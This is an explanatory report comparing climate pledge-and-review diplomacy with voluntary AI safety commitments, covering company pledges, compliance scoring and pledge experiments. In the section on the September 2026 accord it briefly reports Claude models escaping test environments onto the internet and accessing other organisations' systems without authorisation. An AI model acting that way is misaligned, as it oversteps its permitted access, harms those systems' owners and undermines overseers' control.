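# Climate pledge-and-review diplomacy as a model for voluntary AI commitments

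## What is pledge and review, and why is it proposed for AI?

Pledge and review is a form of cooperation in which each party sets its own commitment and all parties periodically review the results together. The best-known example is the 2015 Paris Agreement, a climate treaty under which almost every country sets its own target and plan for cutting greenhouse gas emissions, reports on its progress, and should submit a stronger plan five years later.

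Since 2023, governments have also held a series of summits on artificial intelligence. At these summits, companies that build frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, have made voluntary safety promises. Those promises have no agreed date for renewal, and no international body checks them. Several writers have suggested organising AI commitments on the Paris model. The history of pledge and review helps in judging that suggestion, because climate negotiators first rejected the approach and spent more than a decade on the alternative.

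### From Berlin to Paris

In June 1991, as governments began negotiating a UN climate convention, the United States was refusing any targets, while most other industrialised countries wanted legally binding ones with deadlines. Japan's delegation proposed "pledge-and-review" as a compromise. According to *June 23, 1991* (2025), a post on the climate history blog All Our Yesterdays, states would have signed a convention without commitments, pledged whatever targets they could, and reviewed them later.

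The UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), adopted in 1992, came out fairly close to this. Developed countries took on a non-binding aim of returning their emissions to 1990 levels by 2000. In 1995 the members met in Berlin for the first conference of the parties (COP), now the climate regime's yearly meeting, mainly to decide whether that aim was adequate. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 28 March* (1995), Angela Merkel, then Germany's environment minister and president of the conference, told them it was not. Small island states asked for a protocol obliging developed countries to cut carbon dioxide to 20% below 1990 levels by 2005. The conference instead issued the Berlin Mandate, an instruction to negotiate stronger commitments for developed countries and no new ones for developing countries. In effect, governments gave up on loose pledges after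 three years. Japan's Ministry of the Environment lists the problems the mandate had to fix: the 1992 targets were non-binding, many countries would probably miss them, and the convention had no provisions for concrete action after 2000.

The Kyoto Protocol followed in 1997. Developed countries agreed to cut their combined emissions of six greenhouse gases to at least 5% below 1990 levels between 2008 and 2012, as the Earth Negotiations Bulletin reported. According to *The Paris Agreement and the new logic of international climate politics* (Falkner, 2016), they met this target as a group, but this did little to slow the rise in global emissions. Russia and other post-Soviet states met their targets without effort because their industry had collapsed. Canada missed its target and withdrew, and the United States never ratified the protocol.

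*Paris* (Keohane and Oppenheimer, 2016) attributes much of the trouble to the treaty's design. Negotiators had set precise national targets with little input from domestic politics, and had exempted developing countries just before China and India became major emitters. That exemption became a key reason for American reluctance to ratify. The whole UN process also lacked agreed voting rules. Delegates in Berlin had put off a decision on them and their successors never made one, so everything needed consensus and a few small states could block a text that every large emitter supported.

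Governments expected to agree on a successor to the Kyoto Protocol at Copenhagen in 2009. After two weeks of fruitless talks among diplomats, a small group of leaders, including Barack Obama, Wen Jiabao and Manmohan Singh, wrote the Copenhagen Accord, which replaced negotiated targets with voluntary pledges. This dealt with both of Kyoto's political problems, since no country had to accept a share of the burden that others had set, and large developing countries offered to contribute for the first time. Many other delegations rejected the accord as an affront, both for its content and for how the leaders had produced it.

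In Paris in 2015, six years after failing to adopt the Copenhagen Accord, the parties accepted nearly the same approach. Milkoreit's *The Paris Agreement on Climate Change* attributes much of this change to the US Senate, which has to ratify any treaty that creates new legal obligations for the country and was unlikely to ratify this one. Obama therefore wanted an agreement without such obligations. Parties took up most of the accord's substance at Cancún in 2010, and over the next five years US negotiators built support for the approach, most importantly with China. Milkoreit also credits other causes, including better management of the talks and the shock of Copenhagen itself. On this account, pledge and review is in the treaty partly because of a constitutional obstacle in one country, so its adoption is limited evidence that it is the best available design for cooperation in general.

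The change brought countries in. By mid-December 2015, governments had submitted 160 pledges, in whatever format they liked, covering 187 countries and 95% of global emissions. Keohane and Oppenheimer observe that by then it would have been embarrassing not to submit one. But UNFCCC staff calculated that the pledges would lead to 2.7°C of warming even if every government kept them. The treaty's goal is to stay well below 2°C and to pursue efforts towards 1.5°C. The difference between the pledges' combined effect and this shared goal is called the ambition gap. The Paris negotiators knew about it and left it for later rounds of pledging to close.

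### One turn of the Paris cycle

Suppose a country submitted a plan in 2020 to cut its emissions by 40% by 2030, a target it chose itself. The plan is its nationally determined contribution, or NDC. Under Article 4 of the UNFCCC's *Paris Agreement*, every party must submit an NDC every five years, with enough information for outsiders to understand it, and the UN climate secretariat keeps them in a public registry. The country may adjust its plan at any time to make it more ambitious.

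Each party must then report under the enhanced transparency framework, a set of common rules that Article 13 sets up. It must regularly provide an inventory of its emissions and removals, using methods that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body, has accepted. It must also provide the information others need to track progress towards its pledge. Developing countries that lack the capacity get some flexibility.

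Technical experts review the report. They consider how far the country has carried out its pledge, point out areas for improvement and check that the report follows the common rules. Their tasks under Article 13 do not include judging whether 40% was a fair or sufficient target. The country must also take part in a "facilitative, multilateral consideration of progress", in which other governments consider its record.

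In 2023 all the parties carried out the first global stocktake, which they are to repeat every five years. It assesses whether the world as a whole is on course to meet the treaty's goals, and covers adaptation and finance as well as emissions. It does not assess individual countries, so our country with its 40% would learn that the collective effort fell short but not that its own did.

Each country's next climate pledge, or NDC, was due in 2025. The outcome of the stocktake "shall inform" that pledge, which should go beyond the previous one and reflect the country's "highest possible ambition". This expectation is the ratchet, and the whole design depends on it because the first round of pledges was known to be too weak. However, each government decides how to respond to the stocktake.

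### What the treaty makes binding

Some provisions of the Paris Agreement are legally binding and others are not, depending on the verb. Falkner explains that "shall" creates a legal obligation, "should" makes a recommendation, and "will" only expresses an intent. Parties *shall* submit a pledge every five years, report on it, and undergo expert review. Successive pledges *will* represent a progression, so this ratchet is expected but not legally required. A dispute over "shall" and "should" in a single clause nearly prevented the treaty's adoption. The French presidency resolved it by declaring the disputed word a typing error.

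Countries aren't legally required to reach their targets either. They must pursue domestic measures "with the aim of achieving" their pledges, so a government that tries and fails has broken no law. Keohane and Oppenheimer were unimpressed by this phrase because similar wording in the 1992 convention had been entirely ineffective. Countries that neglect their legal duties face few consequences, since the compliance committee created by Article 15 must be "non-adversarial and non-punitive". Other countries can't withhold a stable climate from a state that breaks its climate promises, whereas a state that breaks World Trade Organization rules can lose trade benefits.

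The Paris Agreement obliges governments to state a target and report on it publicly, and relies on embarrassment to get them to meet it. Keohane and Oppenheimer warned in 2016 that this could only work if outsiders could see what governments were doing. Otherwise, they expected governments to backslide quietly while issuing misleading official statements.

### The AI summits

AI summits now take place regularly, but they do not yet form a cycle of pledge and review. The United Kingdom hosted the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023. At the second, in Seoul in May 2024, companies made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments (the Seoul commitments). Each agreed to publish a safety framework, a policy on which model risks it will test for and what it will do when they cross set thresholds. France and India co-chaired the third in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. The United States and the United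 Kingdom did not sign its closing declaration, although it was only a statement of intent, as Guiao notes in *Is the Paris AI Declaration as vulnerable as the climate accord?* New Delhi hosted the fourth in February 2026, and Geneva will host the next on 21 and 22 June 2027. The Swiss government announced that date at a separate UN meeting, the first Global Dialogue on AI governance, which drew participants from more than 170 countries, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026). Each host runs its own event. For Geneva, La Télé's *Sommet sur l'IA 2027 à Genève* (2026) reports that the Swiss have chosen the motto "Bridging Innovation and Trust", set aside about six million francs and put Fabiola Gianotti, the former head of the physics laboratory CERN, in charge of carrying out the summit's aims.

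### Who wants a Paris Agreement for AI

The argument for copying the Paris Agreement usually starts from the failure of the Kyoto Protocol. *Towards a Global AI Governance Framework Through Lessons from the Paris Agreement*, a 2026 paper from the National University of Singapore, argues that imposing goals on states does not raise participation, and that letting them set goals with complete freedom does not produce results. It proposes a hybrid with Paris's voluntary commitments, peer accountability and shared global goals. States would phase the agreement in, with allowances and technical help for developing countries. The paper's final recommendation is for separate arrangements in separate domains of AI, under an agreement similar to Paris. This is a larger departure from Paris than it may seem, because climate pledges can be added up in tonnes of carbon dioxide, whereas each AI domain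 would presumably need its own goal and measure.

Ana Palacio, a former foreign minister of Spain, proposes a tougher version of pledge and review in her 2026 essay *AI needs its own Paris Agreement*, published in Pearls and Irritations. She would keep the voluntary commitments, regular updates and broad participation, and add testing, limits and verification like those in nuclear arms control. Countries would agree on a definition of frontier models and on thresholds for closer scrutiny. Developers would have to report incidents, protect their model weights (the files that hold a trained model) and accept independent tests of systems that could endanger, for example, biological safety or critical infrastructure. Political bodies would be able to impose consequences on those who ignored their commitments.

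Little of the second half of Palacio's proposal comes from the Paris Agreement. Climate negotiators left out mandatory limits and penalties to get the United States and China into the same treaty, and Palacio herself describes those two countries as competing over AI in the belief that falling behind would leave them vulnerable. She may be right that verification is indispensable where trust is this low. But the Paris Agreement's near-universal membership isn't evidence that states would join an agreement with penalties.

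Harvard International Review's *Envisioning an AI Paris Agreement*, last updated in February 2025, is more guarded, and weighs the analogy without proposing a design. It credits the freedom to set national targets with bringing more than 190 parties into the Paris Agreement. But that freedom also lets states promise little and free-ride on others, and governments with poor records have reason to judge others leniently. The article would mainly carry over the symbolic value of a broad agreement between rivals. It also reports that most experts who compare the two fields would copy a different part of the climate regime, the IPCC, and have a standing body track the state of AI.

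Governments have already begun international scientific assessments of AI. The first International AI Safety Report, the work of 96 experts, came out in January 2025, and the UN now has a scientific panel on AI. Discussing the panel in *AI Has a New Global Referee*, Rondeaux (2026) stresses that the conversation is still at an early stage. Chesterman and Hall (2026), in *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, want to go further and found an international AI agency. Another option is to follow the older climate model, which began with a framework convention in 1992 and added a protocol in 1997. *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach* examines a framework convention for AI, in which states first agree on general obligations and later add detail through protocols.

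Jared Perlo, a policy analyst, sees the climate talks mainly as a warning. In *After Paris* (2025), he points out that it took 21 COPs to reach an agreement whose core provisions on emissions are non-binding and which its own negotiators knew to be insufficient. He thinks AI is moving too fast to repeat that process, so he wants governments to open serious discussions on binding, enforceable agreements at the next summit and to draft text now, so that it is ready if severe risks materialise. He doesn't think scientific disagreement about those risks is a reason to wait, because the Berlin conference of 1995 also acted before a strong consensus existed.

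Berlin is an awkward precedent for Perlo because it led to the Kyoto Protocol. He recognizes this, and faults the negotiators for misjudging what American politicians would ratify. He is also somewhat harsher on Kyoto than Falkner is, stressing that many countries missed their targets, while Falkner stresses that the group as a whole complied. Both agree that global emissions rose anyway. Perlo's underlying disagreement with admirers of the Paris Agreement is over which failure would be worse for AI, an agreement that the leading powers refuse to join or one that they join because it requires so little. The 2025 Paris AI summit offers little support to either side, since its declaration contained no enforceable commitments and the United States, which has the largest AI industry, still refused to sign.

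AI has versions of the Paris cycle's pledges and meetings, but little connects them. The table shows the nearest AI counterpart to each part of the cycle. "None" means that no shared international arrangement does the same job.

| Part of the Paris system | Nearest AI counterpart | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Shared goal: warming well below 2°C (Article 2) | Summit declarations, which state principles without a measurable goal | None |
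| National pledge every five years (Article 4) | The Seoul commitments and company safety frameworks, which come from firms and have no fixed renewal date | Partial |
| Regular report under common rules (Article 13) | Companies' own reports on their models, with no international rules that bind all of them | Partial |
| Expert review of each report (Article 13) | Tests and assessments by national institutes and outside groups, outside any common procedure | None |
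| Global stocktake of collective progress (Article 14) | The International AI Safety Report and the UN scientific panel, which assess the science and not whether pledges add up | None |
| Stronger next pledge, or ratchet (Articles 3 and 4) | Companies revise their safety frameworks when they choose, in either direction | None |
| Compliance committee without penalties (Article 15) | No committee of any kind | None |
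| Yearly COP | AI summits in 2023, 2024, 2025, 2026 and 2027 | Partial |
| Permanent secretariat with a public registry of pledges | A new host organises each summit; Chesterman and Hall propose an agency | None |

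## What have AI companies pledged, and what have they delivered?

AI companies have signed four main sets of joint pledges since July 2023. In December 2026, several also helped write a set of principles that is harder to classify. Most evidence on delivery concerns the 2023 White House commitments and the 2024 Seoul commitments, and it comes from counting what companies have published.

### The White House commitments of 2023

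Sixteen companies signed the Biden administration's eight voluntary AI commitments, in three rounds. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed in July 2023. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed in September, and Apple in July 2024. All of them accepted the same commitments, unlike governments under the Paris Agreement, which write their own targets.

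On safety, the companies promised to have staff and outsiders attack their models in search of dangerous behaviour (red-teaming) and to share information about risks with governments and each other. On security, they promised to protect the weights of unreleased models and to reward outsiders who report flaws. The remaining four commitments, on public trust, cover ways of marking AI-generated audio and images, public reports on each model's capabilities and safety, research on societal risks, and work on problems such as cancer and climate change.

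In the White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023), commitments that mention particular models apply only to models more powerful overall than the industry frontier of the time, which included GPT-4 and Claude 2. Read literally, those commitments would not have applied to a company that stayed just behind the leader. When a second group of companies joined, the White House changed the comparison to each company's own most advanced model, as Wang, Huang and colleagues recount in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025).

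The companies said they would start immediately and intended to continue until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force. The commitments remained in place after the next administration rescinded Biden's executive order on AI, but nobody was responsible for checking whether companies kept them.

### How sixteen companies scored

The White House text also gives no test for deciding whether a company has done enough, so Wang and colleagues had to build one. They divided the text into 30 verbatim excerpts, two to seven per commitment, and used each as an indicator. The commitment on societal risks, for example, became four yes-or-no questions: whether the company empowers its trust and safety teams, advances AI safety research, takes steps to advance privacy, and takes steps to protect children. A company scored 1 on an indicator if the researchers found documents in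 which it showed that it had done what the excerpt describes, and 0 otherwise. Scoring all sixteen companies required 480 of these decisions.

The researchers used material companies had released by 31 December 2024, including blog posts, research papers, model documentation and safety frameworks. They also ran a standard query for each company and indicator through Perplexity, an AI search service, and reviewed the sources it returned. They did not count press reports, leaks or outside analyses.

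The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off, which may explain part of its result. The six highest scorers, all at 60% or above, were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. These six made up the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers, and all had signed in the first round. Earlier signatories tended to score higher. Because these groups overlap so much, it's hard to tell whether early signing, forum membership or simply being a large developer with more to document explains the higher scores.

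Security of model weights was by far the weakest area, with an average of 17%. Its three indicators were cybersecurity practices, a programme for detecting insider threats, and limits on which staff can reach the weights. Across sixteen companies, that average works out to eight points out of a possible 48. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI earned all eight between them, and the other eleven scored zero.

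The eleven companies may still have guarded their weights. Some of them largely do not develop models, so the commitment barely applied to them. Others may have kept quiet because describing their defences could help an attacker. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish evidence of what they had done. A company could have kept the other seven commitments in private and still scored nothing on them.

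A company's score can also be too high, because the researchers relied on what companies published about themselves. A newspaper report that a firm had skipped its red-teaming would not have lowered its score. The scores don't show whether the pledge changed anything, either. OpenAI, for instance, had outsiders red-team GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023, four months before it signed. The 53% is best read as the share of promised actions for which an outsider could find evidence published by the company.

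Wang and colleagues treat this uncertainty as a design flaw in the pledge, and suggest that signatories could report after six months on what they did for each commitment. The Paris Agreement's transparency rules already require similar reporting from countries. The White House commitments had no equivalent requirement, so university researchers had to search for information that each company could have reported itself.

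### The Seoul commitments of 2024

The Seoul commitments come closer to the climate model because each company has to write its own plan. The original sixteen signatories were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu AI. Magic, MiniMax, Nvidia and 01.AI joined later. The list is more international than the White House one, with companies from China, South Korea, France and the United Arab Emirates.

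Each signatory promised to assess the severe risks that its frontier models might pose, and to set thresholds at which those risks would be intolerable unless adequately reduced. It also promised to explain how it would stay below the thresholds and what it would do if a model crossed them. If it could not keep the risks below the thresholds, it committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all."

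This is the strongest promise in any joint pledge by AI companies. But its force depends on the threshold, which each company sets for itself, with input from others such as its home government where appropriate. A company that sets a very high threshold could keep the promise while changing little, much as a country can meet a climate target that it set too low.

The companies promised to publish their safety frameworks by the Paris summit of February 2025. They also promised to be open about how they carried out the commitments, except where openness would increase risk or reveal commercially sensitive information to a degree out of proportion to the public benefit.

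### Who published a safety framework

The Seoul Commitment Tracker, an online scorecard, rated six companies as compliant, four as partly compliant and six as non-compliant. In a later count, eight of twenty signatories had no framework. The second figure is higher because the count covered more companies and measured something different, not because compliance got worse.

The tracker's three groups add up to the sixteen original signatories. It also graded what companies had published, so a firm with an incomplete framework could be placed in the middle group. The later count covers all twenty signatories and records only whether each has a framework. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, listed twelve companies with published frameworks in December 2025. Ten were original signatories: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and xAI. This matches the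 tracker's six compliant and four partly compliant firms. The other two, Magic and Nvidia, joined later.

That leaves IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu from the original group without a framework. Two of the four newcomers, 01.AI and MiniMax, hadn't published one either, which raised the total from six to eight. METR's list is now a year old, so the total would be lower if any of the eight published a framework during 2026.

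Twelve out of twenty is a poor rate for a promise that a company could keep by publishing a document. But the twelve include all the leading American developers, and some of the other eight had little to write about. Inflection, for example, had lost most of its staff to Microsoft two months before it signed. The absence of all three Chinese signatories from the twelve is more worrying, because Chinese companies build most of the strongest models whose weights anyone can download.

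Publishing a framework fulfills only the first part of what the companies promised. It doesn't show that a company follows its own procedures, and some companies have since weakened their frameworks.

Google's release of Gemini 2.5 Pro shows that documentation can lag behind a model even at a company that has published a framework. Google released the model to the public on 25 March 2025 without a model card, the document describing a model and its safety tests, and published one 22 days later, on 16 April. Google had committed in 2023 to report publicly on the safety of significant new models, and in Seoul to be open about how it was managing their risks. TechCrunch reported at the time that Google regarded the release as experimental and planned to publish the card when the model became generally available. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing the company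 of breaking its Seoul promises.

Google's defence depends on what counts as a release, which neither pledge defines precisely enough to settle the matter. The label made little difference to the public, who were already using the model. A compliance score taken in May 2025 would have missed the delay, because the card existed by then. To catch late documentation, a reviewer would have to compare each report's date with the release date.

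### New Delhi changes the subject

In February 2026, at the summit in New Delhi, international frontier developers and Indian companies such as Sarvam AI adopted the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. They pledged to share anonymised, aggregated data on how people use AI, which could help governments study its effects on jobs and skills. They also pledged to strengthen their tests of how well AI systems work in different languages and cultural settings, especially in developing countries.

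Both are reasonable requests, and usage data in particular is hard for governments to collect themselves. But the pledge did not tighten the Seoul thresholds or set a new deadline for the companies that had missed the old one. The AI summits have no ratchet to keep successive pledges on the same problem. The host has a large say in the agenda, and India's priorities differed from Britain's and South Korea's.

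### The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from six companies signed a new two-page pledge at the White House. Some reports call it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, and others call it the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (Kanchwala, 2026) gives the full title, which joins the two names. In an executive order that day, Trump told federal agencies to use the term "super intelligence" for AI.

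*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) uses the first name and *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (Webindia123, 2026) uses the second, but both describe the same four layers of controls and the same signatories. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon, which had signed both the 2023 White House commitments and the Seoul commitments, did not sign, and neither did any of the eight companies on METR's list without a framework. The accord therefore adds duties only for firms that had already published a framework.

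Each company agreed to set up four layers of control:

1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats.
2. An internal team that makes sure the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls are working.
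4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from the other three layers and oversees the fixes.

The controls must also prevent models from hacking or accessing technical systems in unintended ways. Mascellino notes that Anthropic had already reported four cases in which Claude models got from test environments onto the internet and accessed other organisations' systems without authorisation. Meta and OpenAI had also disclosed testing incidents.

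The external auditor is the main advance on the earlier pledges. In 2023 companies promised to let outsiders test their models. Under the accord an outsider must also judge the company's own safeguards, which could reveal problems that a test of the finished model would miss, such as an alarm that nobody monitors. But each company hires its own auditor, who reports to a committee of the company's board. In the Paris system, the country under review does not choose and pay the experts who examine its report.

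The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force, chaired by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that they agreed to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a roadmap for technical controls by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards for those controls should be in place by 31 January 2027. Reports of the signing had named xAI, but the White House listed SpaceX, which Musk also runs, among the companies at this meeting.

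The remaining date, 31 January, is less firm. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying that the companies "will aim to" have a board committee meet by then to review compliance. Stan also points out that companies must hire the auditors by a set date, but the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. None of these deadlines had passed by early December, so there was no record of delivery to judge.

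It is unclear what would happen to a company that missed a commitment. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and that the administration announced no way of enforcing it. Trump suggested that a committee could oversee the industry, but Kanchwala reports that its membership and powers were unclear. The signatories accepted that it may eventually make sense to turn the four layers into law, and Zuckerberg told reporters that the accord was "a start".

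### The Dumfries House Principles

King Charles brought AI leaders together at Dumfries House in Scotland in September 2026 to consider whether they could agree on shared principles. The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that hosts policy discussions, then ran further confidential talks and published ten principles on 4 December. These include making AI serve people and the environment, being prudent at the frontier, sharing benefits and burdens fairly, and keeping humans responsible for the most consequential decisions, as The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026) reports.

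Reports disagree about whether anyone signed the Dumfries House Principles on AI. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, cites the BBC in calling Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft signatories. The Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) describes participants from these companies and Amazon only as contributors. Faisal (2026), in *King Charles Unveils 10 AI Rules Agreed With Google, Nvidia and OpenAI*, reports that the text lists no signatories.

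The foundation's account deserves more weight because the foundation ran the talks and published the result. By that account, the principles are a statement that companies helped draft and, in OpenAI's case, publicly welcomed. This makes them hard to use as a pledge. One principle is that developers build models that are "safe, honest and transparent by design", which almost any company could claim to be doing already. Without a list of signatories, it is also unclear which companies could be held to it. The foundation says it never aimed to prescribe a regulatory system, and that the principles should help people ask the right questions when AI raises new dilemmas.

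### Reviewers, deadlines and consequences

The table compares the texts that deal with safety, and so leaves out the New Delhi commitments.

| Text | Companies | Named reviewer | Deadline | Consequence for a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023–24 | 16 signatories | None | None; meant to last until regulation covers the same issues | None |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | 20 signatories | None with power to check compliance | Safety framework by the Paris summit of February 2025 | None |
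| White House accord, September 2026 | 6 signatories | An auditor that each company hires, and a committee of its board | Added in December: 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 | None announced |
| Dumfries House Principles, December 2026 | Contributors from at least 6 companies | None | None | None |

Companies have gone from promising good conduct in general to promising specific steps by specific dates, though fewer have signed the more demanding text. Like the Paris Agreement, these pledges carry no penalties. The main difference is that results in the climate system are public. In January 2027, anyone will be able to check whether the six companies have announced their auditors, but the public may not be able to find out whether the auditors found that the controls work, because the accord sends those findings to the board and none of the December deadlines covers publishing them.

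## Why might a voluntary pledge change what its maker does?

A pledge with no penalty for breaking it leaves its maker free to do what it would have done anyway. Researchers have suggested several reasons why it might still change behaviour: concern for reputation, reassurance that others will act too, learning from other parties' plans, new domestic supporters, and costs that fall as more parties act. A simple game-theory example shows why a pledge changes behaviour only if at least one of these is present.

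### Five players and a common pot

Five players each hold 10 units of money. They can keep their units or put them in a common pot. Every unit in the pot pays 0.4 to each player, so it produces 2 units for the group. If everyone contributes everything, each player ends up with 20, twice what they would have if nobody contributed.

But a player who gives up a unit gets only 0.4 back. The table shows one player's final holdings.

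| This player's choice | The other four contribute everything | The other four contribute nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Contribute all 10 | 20 | 4 |
| Keep all 10 | 26 | 10 |

A player earns 6 more by keeping the money in both columns. If all five players first pledge to contribute 10, the payoffs stay the same, so a player who cares only about money will still keep everything. Trusting the other four to honour their pledges doesn't change this, because keeping the money still pays 6 more if they do.

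Contributing a unit leaves a player 0.6 worse off on balance, so a reputational penalty of more than 0.6 for each missing unit makes the pledge worth keeping. If the penalty is the same for any shortfall, it must exceed 6 to protect a pledge of 10 and 3 to protect a pledge of 5. If outsiders also notice only one broken pledge in four, the penalty must exceed 24 to protect the pledge of 10.

Even a huge penalty for breaking a pledge does not affect a player who pledges nothing. *Decentralized voluntary agreements do not reduce emissions in a climate change experiment* (Del Ponte, Masiliūnas and Lim, 2025) reports much the same problem among 371 participants in Singapore. In groups of three, participants chose how much to produce for profit, and higher production raised everyone's risk of a disaster that would wipe out their earnings for the round. Some groups could agree on individual limits,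 and some of those also faced fines for exceeding them. Most participants joined the agreements and kept their pledges, but they pledged too little. Pledges, fines and ratings by other players all failed to reduce emissions.

### What happened when players graded each other

In theory, a review without material consequences is "cheap talk", as Barrett (2015) put it, though earlier experiments had found that people respond to social approval and disapproval. *An Experimental Investigation into 'Pledge and Review' in Climate Negotiations* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2016) tested whether such a review would work in a game built to resemble the Paris Agreement. Barrett and Dannenberg put 195 students at the University of Magdeburg into groups of five.

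Each player received five black chips worth €0.10 each and fifteen red chips worth €1 each. Every chip contributed, of either colour, paid €0.05 to everyone in the group. If the group contributed 50 or fewer of its 100 chips, a catastrophe took €20 from every player. Each chip beyond 50 cut the risk of catastrophe by two percentage points, until it reached zero at 100. A group had only 25 black chips, so its players had to contribute red ones to reduce the risk at all. Beyond 50 chips, each red chip contributed was worth an expected €0.45 to every player, so the incentives were close to those of the common pot.

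The players proposed targets for the group, and the median proposal became the target. Each player then pledged an individual contribution and made actual contributions in two stages. Everyone could see all the targets, pledges and contributions, and neither targets nor pledges were binding. In three of the four versions of the game, players also graded each other from 1 (very good) to 6 (insufficient), and the group saw each player's average grade. Depending on the version, the grading came after the pledges, between the two contribution stages, or at the end. The grades did not affect anyone's payment.

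Review raised targets and pledges more reliably than it raised contributions. Players proposed an average target of about 79 chips without review, and about 92 when the review came right after the pledges or at the end. Pledges rose in all three versions with review. Contributions did not increase significantly when the review came early or midway. When it came at the end, they were 19% higher, which narrowly missed statistical significance, and the average risk of catastrophe was 62% instead of 84%. The 19% increase was proportionally as large as the rise in proposed targets. But contributions varied so widely, from 25 to 95 chips in the groups with a final review, that ten groups were too few to settle whether the effect was real.

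The timing of the review also changed what players rewarded. When they graded right after the pledges, they gave bigger promises better grades. When they graded at the end, a bigger promise earned a worse grade for the same contribution, because many players who had promised a lot had not delivered. This is a reason to be wary of applause at a summit where companies announce commitments they have not yet had time to carry out.

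The experiment is only a weak test of public shaming, since the players identified each other only by letters and had no voters or journalists to worry about. But they could see exactly what everyone else had contributed, which governments and companies rarely can. Evidence from existing institutions is also modest. In *Understanding Pledge and Review*, Raiser, Çalı and Flachsland examined research on five international review systems, including those of the World Trade Organization and the International Monetary Fund. They conclude that review alone gives states few incentives to make significant policy changes, and that the political context largely determines how well it works.

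### Reassurance

Many people play the common-pot game as conditional cooperators, willing to contribute as long as others do, rather than as the table suggests they should. For them, a pledge is useful information about what others will do.

In Barrett and Dannenberg's game, review affected contributions only indirectly, if at all. It led players to set higher targets, which led to higher pledges, and players who saw higher pledges expected more from the others and contributed more themselves. But this reassurance was fragile. Conditional cooperators who saw a free rider, defined as someone who gave five chips or fewer in the first stage, cut their own contributions in the second. Only one of the 11 groups that contributed at least 75 chips contained a free rider, while the six groups that contributed 50 or fewer averaged 1.66 free riders each.

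Lippert and Tremewan (2021), in *Pledge-and-review in the laboratory*, tested a rule that better protects conditional cooperators, people who contribute if others do. Two players each held 12 units and chose how many to pledge to a common pot, but the pledges took effect only if both players then voted to accept them. In one version, each player kept the original 12 if either voted no. If one player pledged 12 and the other 6, the first would lose 1.5 units in a veto and the second 7.5, so the player who pledged less had more to lose. Adding the vote raised the players' combined earnings, and in this version the improvement lasted all twenty rounds, whereas contributions in such games usually decline.

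Under the Paris Agreement and the Seoul commitments, a government or company has no right to cancel everyone's pledges if the others offer too little. AI companies can see whether a rival has published a safety framework, but they know much less about whether the rival follows it. Therefore, a company that would gladly be careful if its rivals were too gets only limited reassurance from their promises.

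### Who pledges too much

Governments make climate pledges that later governments have to carry out. In *Shaming Paris*, Melnick and Smith (2025) model how this affects the pledges. In their model, a Green party and a Brown party compete for office, and Brown finds emission cuts more costly. The party in power sets a national pledge, voters elect a government, and the winner decides how much to cut emissions. Other countries then shame the winner if it appears to have fallen short of the pledge.

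In the model, a party that makes an effort *a* gains *a* and loses λ*a*²/2, where λ measures how burdensome it finds the effort. Without a pledge, it would choose an effort of 1/λ. If being shamed lowers its payoff by σ and outsiders can observe effort accurately, the party will keep any pledge up to (1 + √(2λσ))/λ. If it has pledged more than that, it will choose 1/λ and accept the shame.

Suppose λ is 1 for Green and 2 for Brown, and shaming costs either party 1. Green would choose an effort of 1 by itself, and Brown 0.5. Fear of shame would make Green keep a pledge of up to about 2.4 and Brown one of up to 1.5. What they pledge depends on what they want:

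- If both parties care only about policy, Green pledges 1, which Brown will have to honour if it wins. Brown pledges 0.5 or less. It can't force Green to do less than Green wants.
- If both care only about winning, Green again pledges 1, so that voters can expect the same climate policy from either party. Brown pledges about 2.4. Voters know that Green would carry out this expensive pledge and that Brown would not, which makes Brown more attractive to the typical voter.

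The party that cares least about the climate therefore pledges too much, provided it badly wants to win and Green fears shame enough to keep the pledge. Stronger shaming makes this tactic more effective. Melnick and Smith open with Boris Johnson's Conservative government in Britain, which pledged in 2020 to cut emissions by 68% by 2030. In 2023 Rishi Sunak, also a Conservative, delayed measures towards the country's net-zero target, but he still lost the 2024 election. The case fits parts of the model, but it doesn't show that Johnson intended the pledge as an electoral trap.

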